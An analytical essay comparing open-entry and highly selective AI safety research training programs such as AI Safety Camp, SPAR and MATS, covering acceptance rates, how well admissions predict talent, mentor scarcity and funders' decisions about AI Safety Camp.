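# Open-entry and highly selective training programs for AI safety researchers

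## What the programs offer and whom they admit

AI safety training programs are fixed-term research placements for people who want to enter AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Participants spend a few months on a project under someone more experienced and usually leave with a paper or report to show to employers. Organisers and funders count this as field-building, which is work that increases the number or ability of people in a field, as distinct from doing the field's research, though participants also do research while they learn.

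A program's limited budget can fund either many places with light support, such as a project, a team and a weekly video call, or a few places with heavy support (a stipend, an office, computing power and a senior researcher's attention). Open-entry programs set a low admission bar so that many people can try research, though they may still turn applicants away. Selective mentored programs admit a small share of applicants and pair them with established researchers, usually full-time and with pay.

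### Six programs

AI Safety Camp runs online for three months. People with a project idea and some research experience apply to be a project lead (also called a research lead) and run a team. The organisers help each lead turn the idea into a plan, and the lead then reads the project's applications and picks the team members. The 2026 edition had 27 projects at ten hours a week, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. Applications to join a team in the next edition closed on November 29, 2026.

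Like the camp, SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is remote and lasts three months. Its projects come from mentors at organisations such as Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. Mentors are experienced researchers who guide a participant's project and development. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Projects take 5 to 20 hours a week, and many successful participants had never done research before. Neither SPAR nor the camp pays its participants.

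MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the best-known of the selective programs. It runs full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a second office in London. MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who tracks the project and helps when it stalls. Afterwards they may apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts roughly 80% of those who applied got one. For the cohort starting January 19, 2027, MATS offers a stipend, computing resources, and free housing and food. It chooses fellows for that cohort through a general application, tests and a ranking by mentors.

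LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) runs a 13-week program in which each team writes one academic paper. Participants spend the first week comparing candidate projects, then join a team of three or four under a supervisor. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemistry and physics PhDs who had never worked directly on AI safety.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, hosts the five-month *Astra Fellowship*. Fellows get weekly mentorship, and staff help them find jobs or start organisations. The newest cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

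The AI company Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the projects with the researchers who pitched them. The results are meant for publication. Anthropic says the program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It took applications until October 18, 2026 for a cohort that starts in January.

| Program | Latest cohort | Length | Hours | Pay | Place | Who leads the work | Cohort size | Acceptance rate |
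|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Jan–Apr 2026 | 3 months | 10 a week | None | Online | Project lead | 27 projects | |
| SPAR | Feb–May 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 a week | None | Online | Mentor | 137 projects | 13–33% (fall 2025) |
| MATS | From Jan 2027 | 10–12 weeks | 40 a week | $19,200 | Berkeley, London | Mentor | 120 fellows (summer 2026) | About 5% (summer 2026) |
| LASR Labs | Jan–Apr 2027 | 13 weeks | Full-time | £15,000 | London | Supervisor of a team of 3–4 | | |
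| Astra | Sep 2026–Feb 2027 | 5 months | Full-time | $8,400 a month | Berkeley | Mentor | | |
| Anthropic Fellows | From Jan 2027 | 4 months | Full-time | Stipend | | Anthropic researcher | | About 1.6% |

Blank cells mark figures missing from the organisers' announcements. The figure for the Anthropic Fellows Program comes from *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), which cites a May 2026 roadmap that put applications above 2,000. Larkin also repeats the roadmap's estimates of acceptance rates, which are 3–10% for the selective full-time programs and about 20% for the part-time remote ones.

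### How open is open entry?

An acceptance rate of 20% is high compared with MATS's, but most applicants are still rejected. SPAR's rate depends on whether one counts applications or people, because mentors decide on each project application separately. In fall 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

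Some of that rise may come from keener or better-prepared people sending more applications, but most of it would occur anyway because more applications give more chances of success. If we take the middle of each band and assume that every application has the same independent chance of success, the chance per application is about 9%, 5% and 5%. A single application to a program with a reputation for openness is therefore roughly as likely to fail as an entire application to MATS, where one person may apply to any number of streams (a stream is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda).

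Selectivity varies even more within SPAR. Its most popular project that season received 249 applications and its least popular received five. A mentor who took four people onto the most popular project would have accepted 1.6% of its applicants, the rate Larkin repeats for the Anthropic Fellows Program, while the mentor with five applicants could have taken nearly all of them.

Acceptance rates have also fallen sharply at some programs. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, which would make it an open-entry program by today's standards, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Pivotal Research, which runs a full-time fellowship in London, reports a rate of about 3.5%. Part-time, remote programs are not reliably easy to enter either, since the Future Impact Group's was fairly accessible to newcomers in 2023 but now accepts fewer than 2% of applicants.

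### The bar, the places and the pool

It is tempting to read these falling rates as rising standards. An acceptance rate mixes three quantities, though: the admission bar (how good an applicant must be), the number of places, and the size of the applicant pool. Suppose *N* people apply, a share *q* of them clear the bar, and the program has *K* places. It can admit no more people than it has places for, and no more than clear the bar, so

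acceptance rate = min(*q*, *K*/*N*).

The acceptance rate reflects the admissions bar only when places are plentiful, because it then equals *q*. When places are short, the rate is *K*/*N*, which doesn't depend on the bar.

A program can look twice as selective because its acceptance rate has halved, even if its standard for admission hasn't changed. For example, suppose a program has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 meet the standard. It accepts 10% of applicants, and a qualified applicant has, on average, a one in three chance of getting in. If applications double to 2,000 the next year, and the standard and the mix of applicants stay the same, 600 qualified people compete for the same 100 places. The acceptance rate falls to 5%, and a qualified applicant's average chance falls to one in six.

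The acceptance rate would also be 5% if the extra thousand applicants all fell below the bar. The program would still have 300 qualified people for 100 places, and each of them would still have a one-in-three chance on average. Unlike in the first case, the program would not be turning away more qualified people than before.

Programs rank applicants, so one that always takes its top 100 will have a higher cut-off when more good people apply, even if its stated requirements don't change. The selective programs' stated requirements are fairly modest. MATS welcomes applicants of all backgrounds and levels of experience. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, earlier work in machine learning or published papers. Astra does not require experience in AI safety, but for its policy side, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* calls for "strong familiarity with catastrophic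 risks from AI". Yet by anecdotal accounts, the typical person admitted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. If those accounts are right, competition has raised the cut-off far above the stated requirements.

MATS's history is consistent with growing competition for places. It received a record 2,368 applications for the 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort, an acceptance rate of about 5%. The rate was 33% in 2022, and because the 2026 cohort was the largest MATS had planned, applications must have grown more than sixfold. The rate rose slightly between summer 2025 and summer 2026, but acceptance rates alone don't show whether MATS relaxed its standards that year or raised them after 2022.

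SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than open slots, and that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. SPAR has reasons to be kind in such a message, but if the statement is accurate, admissions are limited by the number of places. If a funder paid for more places and found the mentors, applicants who already meet SPAR's standard would fill them. In a program limited by a shortage of qualified applicants, extra places would stay empty unless the program lowered its standard.

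### The ladder

Many people in the field see the programs as successive stages, from an introductory course to a first project to a competitive fellowship. On this view, the open and selective programs hardly compete, because they serve people at different points in their careers.

A readiness grid from September 2026 arranges training options by stage and by kind of work (technical research, policy and governance, and a general column for operations and communications). Stage 0 covers hackathons, reading groups and self-study, which are open to anyone. Stage 1 consists of structured introductions with a low bar for entry, such as the courses run by BlueDot, a training organisation. Stage 2 is for a first piece of mentored research and includes AI Safety Camp, SPAR, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA (a paid ten-week fellowship in Cambridge). Stage 3, the "frontier", includes MATS, Astra and the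 Anthropic Fellows Program. The grid's author filled it in with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude and described the placements as "somewhat vibes based".

One reader of the grid called it "wild" to put SPAR and the camp in the same box as ERA, and would instead sort programs into part-time unpaid ones, full-time paid competitive ones, and an elite tier above those. That division is better for a funder, because Stage 2 of the grid includes both ten unpaid hours a week online and 13 weeks of full-time work in London with a £15,000 stipend. The grid does not follow acceptance rates either, since Pivotal, at about 3.5%, is a stage below MATS, at about 5%. It is meant to show how much a person should know before applying, which is useful to applicants and explains why programs with such different budgets can share a box.

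In the 2024 discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a past participant judged the camp's projects to be weaker than those of MATS, but also thought its people were more junior, so the camp felt "more like an early educational program". The same person thought it was clearly worth continuing, given its cost.

Some people do move from one program to another. In a count of fellows' careers, 13 had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches machine learning engineering. These numbers are small beside cohorts of 120, and they don't show whether the earlier program helped or whether the same people would have reached MATS without it. This progression also depends on beginners being able to get into entry-level programs. One such program, the Future Impact Group, now accepts fewer than 2% of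 applicants, so most beginners who apply there need another way to get a first project.

### Do the two kinds of program back different research?

If open and selective programs trained people in different subjects, comparing their results would partly mean comparing the subjects. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes to see what the programs back. Garg treats every project as a bet on where the next researchers should train.

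The programs' descriptions of their work overlap substantially. MATS, SPAR and the camp all host projects on mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal workings of neural networks), AI control (ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do) and policy. The camp and MATS also host work on agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical line of research. SPAR and MATS have each added biosecurity.

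AI Safety Camp takes on a wider range of projects than MATS, LASR Labs or the Anthropic fellows program. Its 2026 projects ranged from interpretability to efforts to stop or pause AI development. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, on the 2025 edition, describes a team that made short videos about AI companies' conduct and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. Another team worked on simulator theory, which treats a language model as something that simulates characters, rather than as a tool or an agent, the more familiar views. A street campaign would not clearly fit any of MATS's seven tracks. LASR Labs wants every project to address a concrete threat, and the Anthropic fellows work on questions that fit the company's research priorities.

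SPAR is open-entry, yet its research subjects look much like those of MATS. The two programs draw mentors from some of the same organizations, including Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and LawZero, and MATS itself has supplied mentors to SPAR. The range of research seems to depend mostly on who may propose a project, and much less on how many people the program admits. SPAR is therefore more comparable to MATS than the camp is. When MATS is compared with the camp, part of any difference in published papers will come from projects that were never meant to produce one.

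## How well selection finds talent

The case for spending mainly on selective programs assumes that they can identify the people who will do the best work. Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp, challenged that assumption in January 2024 in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal she had written with her co-organiser Remmelt Ellen. A commenter, Thomas Kwa, had suggested that funders might have good reasons for turning the camp down. He argued that because MATS had become more prestigious, the camp should not be expected to attract the best people.

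Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average. But she replied that anyone who thinks only MATS-style programs are worth running has to believe both that only top talent matters and that MATS and similar programs select perfectly, never rejecting anyone worth accepting. She called the belief in perfect selection "kind of insane". She suspected that the claim about top talent was also wrong, but she wasn't sure and did not argue it.

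### Do her opponents need perfect selection?

Linsefors refutes the claim that selection is perfect, which almost nobody would defend. A sceptical funder can accept that MATS turns away many good people and still oppose funding the camp. Missed talent (people whom a program rejects but who would have done well) may be such a small share of those rejected that finding them costs more than it is worth. Some of them may get into another program. An open program might also admit them but teach them too little to make a difference. The real disagreement is about how much missed talent there is and how hard it is to reach.

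If a few researchers produce most of the value, rejecting one of them is a very large loss. Funders who believe this have more reason than most to worry about selection errors.

A program can also choose only among people who apply. Linsefors pointed out that some people cannot take the time off for MATS but can manage a part-time online program. MATS's rejection figures don't include these people, however good its selection is. One former camp participant, noting how cheap the camp was, guessed that it would be worth running even if one gave 80% weight to the view that only top talent matters and 20% to the view that programs should reach a wider group.

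### The MATS admissions data

The most detailed evidence on selection comes from *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) generated in May 2026 to plan its next admissions round. It has no named author, but it draws on MATS's internal records of applications, mentor ratings and alumni publications. It covers 2,203 applicants to the summer 2026 cohort, fewer than the 2,368 applications MATS has reported elsewhere.

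MATS first used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then graded the remaining applicants against rubrics. For the empirical track, by far the largest, the grades were combined into a score that weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. This score largely decided who reached stage 3, where 804 people applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of the pool, and put the other 63 on a waiting list, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

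Those 63 people are evidence that selection is imperfect, since a mentor thought each of them good enough to rank. But they are a small group, and it matters far more how many of the roughly 2,000 people whom no mentor ranked would have done well. That depends on predictive validity, or how closely admission scores track later performance.

MATS tested how well application features, such as education, coding score and reviewers' marks, predicted mentors' ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a regression on these features explained 7.7% of the variance in ratings in the first cohort (57 fellows), 33.9% in the second (67) and 26.4% in the third (55), equivalent to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. MATS summarises the result as less than 25% of variance, which is true of the first cohort and of the average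 of the three, but not of the two later cohorts. *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists smaller samples for the first two cohorts, 37 and 58.

With samples this small, some of the fit is noise. If *k* predictors have nothing to do with the outcome, a regression on *n* people will still explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variance on average. MATS seems to have used five predictors for the earliest cohort and nine for the others, if it entered its three counts of background items separately. Unrelated predictors would then explain about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 of the variance on average, so the earliest cohort's 0.077 would be no better than chance, and only the 0.339 would be clearly better.

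The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that one underlying factor accounts for 60–80% of the variance. Mentors who liked a fellow's research tended to give the fellow higher scores on everything.

Publications are a less subjective outcome. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs (areas under the curve) for four cohorts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fellow who later published had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen fellow who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1. The four AUCs fell between 0.72 and 0.78, but the cohorts had only 21 to 87 people. In the smallest, where 10 of the 21 had published, the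 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.97. MATS also tested each model on the same people whose data were used to fit it, which makes the model look better than it would on new applicants. In the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for past publications, so much of the predictive power may come from the tendency of people who have published to publish again.

### Why admitted fellows give a low estimate

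Another problem, called range restriction, pushes the estimates in the opposite direction. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, who resemble one another because they all got through the same selection. Suppose scores and performance are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5 among all applicants. If a program admits the top 5.7% by score, the correlation among those admitted will be only about 0.21. MATS did not select on a single score, so the effect on its correlations is probably smaller, but a weak correlation among fellows is compatible with a much stronger one among all applicants.

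The composite score shows this kind of drop. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score's AUC for predicting whether a mentor would rank an applicant was 0.82 across the whole empirical track and 0.68 among those who reached stage 3. Part of the 0.82 is circular, because people with low scores rarely reached the stage at which a mentor could rank them. The 0.68 is therefore fairer, though it measures agreement with mentors' choices rather than performance. MATS also found almost no correlation between the composite and an external take-home test among the 87 applicants who had completed it, but those applicants had already been through most of the filtering.

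Range restriction also complicates what MATS calls the CodeSignal paradox, named after the company whose coding test it used. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but applicants admitted despite a poor coding score usually have some other strength, such as research experience. Coding skill can therefore look useless or even harmful among those admitted, even when it helps in the wider pool.

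### How many of the best get in

To illustrate how much talent a program could miss at these correlations, suppose that admission scores and true performance are jointly normal with correlation *r*, that the program admits the 126 of 2,203 applicants with the highest scores, and that "the best" are the 126 who would perform best.

| Correlation *r* | Share of the best admitted | The best, admitted | The best, rejected | The best as a share of all rejected |
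|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 5.7% | 7 | 119 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 19 | 107 | 1 in 19 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 33 | 93 | 1 in 22 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 50 | 76 | 1 in 27 |

Selection does far better than a lottery but still misses most of the best people, even at a correlation of 0.7, which is higher than any MATS found among its fellows. Exceptional people have better odds but can still be rejected. A person three standard deviations above the mean (about three people in a pool this size) would get in 46% of the time at *r* = 0.5 and 77% at *r* = 0.7.

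Linsefors is therefore right that selective programs leave a lot of talent behind, but the last column supports her opponents' case. At *r* = 0.5, about one admitted applicant in four is among the best, compared with one rejected applicant in 22. A program that filled its places at random from the rejected applicants would need nearly six times as many places to find the same number of top people. It could still be better value if each place cost less than a sixth as much and helped the person equally. It would need about three times as many places at *r* = 0.3 and eleven times as many at *r* = 0.7, so the better the selection, the cheaper each open place has to be.

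An open program does not have to choose at random, and a person rejected once can still enter the field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If a top applicant had a 26% chance of admission at each of three programs, and the programs made independent mistakes, the applicant would have a 59% chance of getting into at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because programs that look for the same publications and references will tend to reject the same people.

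The little direct evidence about individual judgement also suggests that evaluators struggle most to identify the very best people. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), published by Lawrence Chan, includes a retrospective by an anonymous senior safety researcher on 60 junior people who were already motivated by AI safety. The researcher compared how promising each had seemed at their first meeting with how promising they seemed at the time of the retrospective. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, and most scores lay between 5 and 8. The two people who ended up looking best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average", while those who had first seemed most promising mostly stayed promising or slipped a little. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the researcher was guessing at old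 impressions from memory and a single meeting gives less information than a full application.

Watching people work for longer would give better information. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some thought that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others proposed four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. AI Safety Camp's part-time projects could provide some of the same information if someone with good judgement observed them.

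### Do the missed come back?

Rejecting talented applicants does less harm if they reapply and get in. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 applicants who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but nearly half of those ranked.

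MATS attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages, because the difference narrows among empirical-track applicants who reached stage 3. Mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants in that group and 14.6% of the first-timers. The ratio between the two rates falls from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap in percentage points grows from 9 to 11. The two groups had nearly the same average composite score at that stage (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors apparently saw something in returning applicants that the score did not measure.

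MATS may have overlooked these people the first time, or they may have improved since, in which case the earlier rejection could have been correct. People who came close to the cut-off are also more likely to reapply than people who were far from it, and repeat applicants know better what reviewers want. The form asked only whether a person had applied before, so some of the 567 may have been former fellows. To tell these explanations apart, MATS would need to link each applicant's earlier scores and result to the new ones, which it recommends doing.

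Many of the talented applicants whom selection misses don't reapply. One earlier cohort drew 1,454 completed applications. Even if every returning applicant in 2026 had come from that cohort, about 60% of its applicants would not have applied again that year. Some will have found jobs or other programs, and others will have given up. Chan knew of several people who left AI safety after a rejection from MATS or a similar program.

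Linsefors also saw support for her case in the camp participants who went on to MATS. She took this as proof that the camp can support people whom MATS's selection doesn't yet recognise. MATS may have undervalued these people all along, or the camp may have made them good enough to get in. The camp deserves some credit either way, but only the first explanation would be evidence that selection fails. If they had never applied to MATS before joining the camp, neither explanation is established, because they might have got in without it.

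### What admission rewards

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thinks that selective programs increasingly select for the wrong qualities, which is a different problem from measuring the right ones badly. He argued this in late 2025 in reply to *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS. Kidd had written that the field can grow without lowering its quality, because grantmakers and programs such as MATS can enforce high standards.

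Habryka answered that the people a program filters out do not go away. As a field gains money and prestige, it attracts people who want the position more than they care about the risks, and they learn to look like what evaluators want, so the signals evaluators rely on stop being useful. Kidd replied that MATS felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards, and that its bar had risen with every program for four years. Habryka found this claim alarming, and thought that the median participant had become steadily worse and that, by the end of a program, half could not explain why AI might be an existential risk.

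Kidd disputed that figure, writing that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen while the acceptance rate had fallen sharply. Habryka did not find the acceptance rate persuasive, since the number of applicants would also grow if the argument were right. Habryka suspected that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd largely accepted this description of the mentors but thought the change was good. Kidd added that even the technical mentors whom Habryka rates highly mostly seem to care about research ability and to think that strategy can be learned on the job. Much of their disagreement is thus about which abilities the field needs, and better admissions data would not settle that.

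In the 2026 analysis, average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026, and the share of fellows with high ratings showed no clear trend, according to MATS. These results are hard to reconcile with Kidd's claim of a consistent rise, at least for those cohorts, and they don't support Habryka's claim of a decline. Mentors change from one cohort to the next and may expect more as the field matures, so flat ratings could hide a real change in either direction.

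The data on concern about risk look better for MATS, but they are weak evidence against Habryka. Applicants had to rank a list of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely each ranking matched its own. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants with the closest match and 3.8% of the fifth with the poorest, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. Selection therefore favours people who share MATS's view of the risks, or who know what it is. Habryka's complaint is about ambitious people who learn the expected answer, which an applicant can do in an afternoon.

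An alumnus of both an early cohort and a 2025 one gave a more mixed account in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. He or she said the later cohort had fewer very weak people but also fewer who stood out, and that some fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk, although most were very concerned about it. One person's memory of two cohorts proves little, but it roughly fits what MATS concluded from its data, that applications are good for weeding out weak candidates and poor at identifying the strongest. Another commenter suggested that people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first cohorts, so later and larger ones had to recruit from people newer to the subject, which would explain the change without any gaming of the selection process.

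Kidd also offered to bet that SPAR participants have a lower average research impact than MATS fellows. Habryka didn't dispute that prediction, and had never claimed that MATS would do better to admit everyone. Kidd would probably win, but the result would not show whether MATS had chosen better people or trained them better. SPAR could also have outstanding participants despite a lower average. Kidd suggested a long-term comparison of several programs' participants, but acknowledged that differences in selection and training could confound it.

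MATS could learn more about how well its selection works by tracking the 2,077 applicants it made no offer to in summer 2026. It already has their scores, and the fellowship cannot have affected their later careers. If the higher scorers among them went on to do much better work, MATS would know that its scores predict the quality of later work across most of the applicant pool. Tracking them would also show how many became good researchers anyway.

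## Mentor time and the quality of project leads

Even a program that could pick out every talented applicant would need people to guide them, and experienced researchers have little time to spare. In early 2019, AI Safety Camp's organisers asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker within EA Funds, to pay for a camp near Madrid. They wrote in their application, quoted in the LTFF's *April 2019* payout report, that established researchers had no time to supervise a large number of students.

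The shortage is also the basis of an argument against open-entry programs. Good mentors are few, and time they spend with weaker participants is time they can't spend with stronger ones, who would do more with it. On this view, programs should select the strongest people and reserve the mentors for them, and a program with a low bar can do harm even if everyone in it learns something.

The argument assumes that the strongest participants also gain the most from a mentor. Suppose a first weekly hour of mentoring adds 10 units of useful research to a strong participant's output and a second adds 4, while a first hour adds 6 to a weaker participant's. A mentor with two hours a week should then give one to each, for a total gain of 16 instead of 14. But if a few people produce nearly all the value, the weaker participant's gain may be closer to half a unit than to 6, in which case the mentor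 should give both hours to the stronger one.

The argument also fails if the mentor would never have spent the hour on a stronger participant, and Linda Linsefors defended the camp on this basis.

### Leads whom other programs do not use

Thomas Kwa wrote in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the camp might be making poor use of mentors' time if the best applicants now went to MATS. He added that using mentors' time well was one of the reasons for MATS's success.

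Linsefors replied that the camp was not drawing on those mentors. MATS takes its mentors from a small pool of well-known people and has to make the most of them. The camp lets anyone apply to lead a project, so it finds "research leads you've never heard of", who are happy to give their time in exchange for help with their projects. She thought there were still dozens of people able and willing to mentor, and hundreds worth mentoring, after MATS had taken the top mentors and talent.

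If Linsefors is right about who the leads are, the camp takes no mentors away from MATS, but inexperienced people end up leading other inexperienced people. Linsefors asked how that could go well, and answered that a research lead has an easier job than a mentor because the lead only has to plan and run one project, not guide anyone's wider development. The camp also requires leads to work on their projects themselves. This takes more time than most mentors give, but she thought it largely made up for the leads' inexperience.

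Interviews with alumni of earlier editions give her view some support. In those editions, teams chose their own projects and had outside mentors. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* reports that the mentors' help was of surprisingly low value. Most mentors did not put in many hours, so the teams made the decisions, and the mentors occasionally gave advice and proofread the final report. A lead who works on the project every week could easily be more useful. Mentors who put in more hours were more valuable, as one would expect if good mentoring is valuable and scarce.

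### How MATS and SPAR choose mentors

MATS is selective about mentors as well as fellows, and it accepted 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 program. For the camp's ninth edition, in early 2024, the organisers turned down about a third of the proposals in one part of the program and a fifth in the other. A prospective project lead was therefore two and a half to three times as likely to get into the camp as a prospective mentor was to get into MATS. The comparison is rough, because MATS is choosing a supervisor and the camp is mostly judging a plan. The camp's organisers were unpaid at the time and said they wanted to examine plans more closely.

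MATS's figure also suggests that the shortage is narrower than the argument implies. Far more people want to mentor at MATS than it accepts, so willing mentors are not scarce, but there may be too few who meet its standard. Adam Gleave, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, had already written in the fund's *May 2021* report that mentorship might soon stop being a major bottleneck, because growing numbers of senior safety researchers were finishing their degrees and many wanted faculty posts.

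Linsefors's reply applies only partly to SPAR. SPAR asks mentors to be at about the level of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone who has just finished MATS can mentor there. MATS would rarely choose such a person as a mentor, so it loses nothing when they join SPAR. But some of SPAR's other mentors come from organisations where MATS also recruits mentors.

SPAR mentors have given between 2 and 10 hours a week. If each of the 137 projects in spring 2026 took that much, SPAR used between 274 and 1,370 mentor hours a week. By comparison, an hour a week for each of MATS's 120 summer fellows comes to 120 hours. Even if only a minority of SPAR's mentors could have worked for MATS, their time would matter if MATS were short of mentors. But MATS turns away nearly three-quarters of its mentor applicants, so it may not have had room for them. Many would probably have spent the time on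 their own research instead. Losing that research time is a drawback of SPAR, but it is unrelated to the strength of SPAR's participants.

The camp depends on its leads running worthwhile projects, and each time the LTFF received an application, it had to judge whether they did.

### The LTFF's early grants

The LTFF made four grants to the camp between 2019 and 2021, totaling $180,000. Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, publicly explained each one.

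The first grant, for $25,000, paid for the camp near Madrid. Habryka had heard good things from past participants, saw few other openings for newcomers in Europe, and thought the cost was small compared with the likely benefit. He worried that people living together for days might come into conflict, and that a mediocre camp might become the centre of AI safety in Europe because there was so little else there.

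He was less sure about the second grant, of $41,000, and in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report he called it the grant he was most uncertain about that round. His biggest concern was that participants got too little feedback and mentorship. Every participant in the second camp had produced a write-up or some code, but as far as he could tell, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it. After approving the grant, he discovered that some of the praise he had collected was for a different event, a summer school with some of the same organisers. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more.

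Less than three months later, Habryka (2019) recommended $29,000 for a camp in Toronto. By then he had contacted more past participants, whose replies were mostly positive, and had come to think that such programs mattered more than he had assumed.

The fullest review came before the fourth grant, of $85,000, in 2021. Habryka surveyed some alumni and talked to several who had gone on to promising work. He found that the lack of mentorship, which he had identified as the camp's main weakness in 2019, had hardly improved. But some alumni had benefited greatly, none reported serious harm, and everyone he reached thought the camp had been at worst a slightly poorer use of time than the alternative. He kept funding it because it was cheap, there were few similar programs, and he did not expect a better one to appear if it closed.

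### Why Habryka recommended against a later edition

Habryka described his change of mind in January 2024, in the discussion of the camp's appeal. The camp was about to rely more heavily on research leads, so he assessed the leads and their teams directly. He was "unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads" and thought the leads were much worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but eventually recommended against the grant. He still felt good about the earlier grants, but no longer thought the record of past camps was a reliable guide to future ones.

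The camp had avoided competing for mentors by recruiting leads whom nobody else was using. It then lost the support of its most reliable funder because of the quality of those leads.

Habryka thought the edition he had turned down was the virtual one of 2023, but a grants database lists $72,500 from the LTFF for stipends at that edition. The fund may have gone against his advice, since he was one of several managers, or it may have paid for stipends but refused salaries. He may also have misremembered, and the edition he turned down may have been the ninth, in early 2024. That would fit the organisers' account, in which he was also not very interested in their projects on stopping AI, a separate stream in that edition.

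It matters which edition he meant, because teams from the two raised very different amounts afterwards. According to the organisers, by early 2025 a 2023 team that worked on policy proposals for high-risk AI had raised $594,000 from four funders, more than any other project in the camp's history. They listed only $20,000 for teams from the ninth edition, which had had a year less to raise money. Habryka may have overlooked a strong team if he was judging the 2023 leads, unless it was one of the few he liked, but the later grants give little reason to think him wrong if he meant the ninth edition.

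According to the same list, later grants to all the camp's projects total $1.4 million, with about two-thirds going to two teams. The second team, which argued that very capable AI cannot be made safe, received $305,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another grantmaker. These grants show that other funders saw promise in the projects, but grants fund future work, so they are weak evidence of how good the research turned out to be.

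Lucius Bushnaq took part in 2022, when established mentors proposed the projects. Bushnaq looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average. This judgment is well informed but hardly neutral, since Bushnaq's team went on to win LTFF money and its research continued at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From the "last camp" to the twelfth

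The camp's money problems began before Habryka explained his decision. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and the organisers set aside $255,000 in case they had to return the money. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. One left, and Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers, with 130 participants on 26 projects. They had $99,000 from SFF, but they could spend it only on stipends, not on paying anyone to run the edition.

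In their January 2024 appeal, they warned that there would be no tenth edition without new money. Bushnaq had given €5,000, and five other donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, provided the total there reached $28,000. A minimal edition would cost $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organisers for four months, and a normal one with stipends would cost $313,000.

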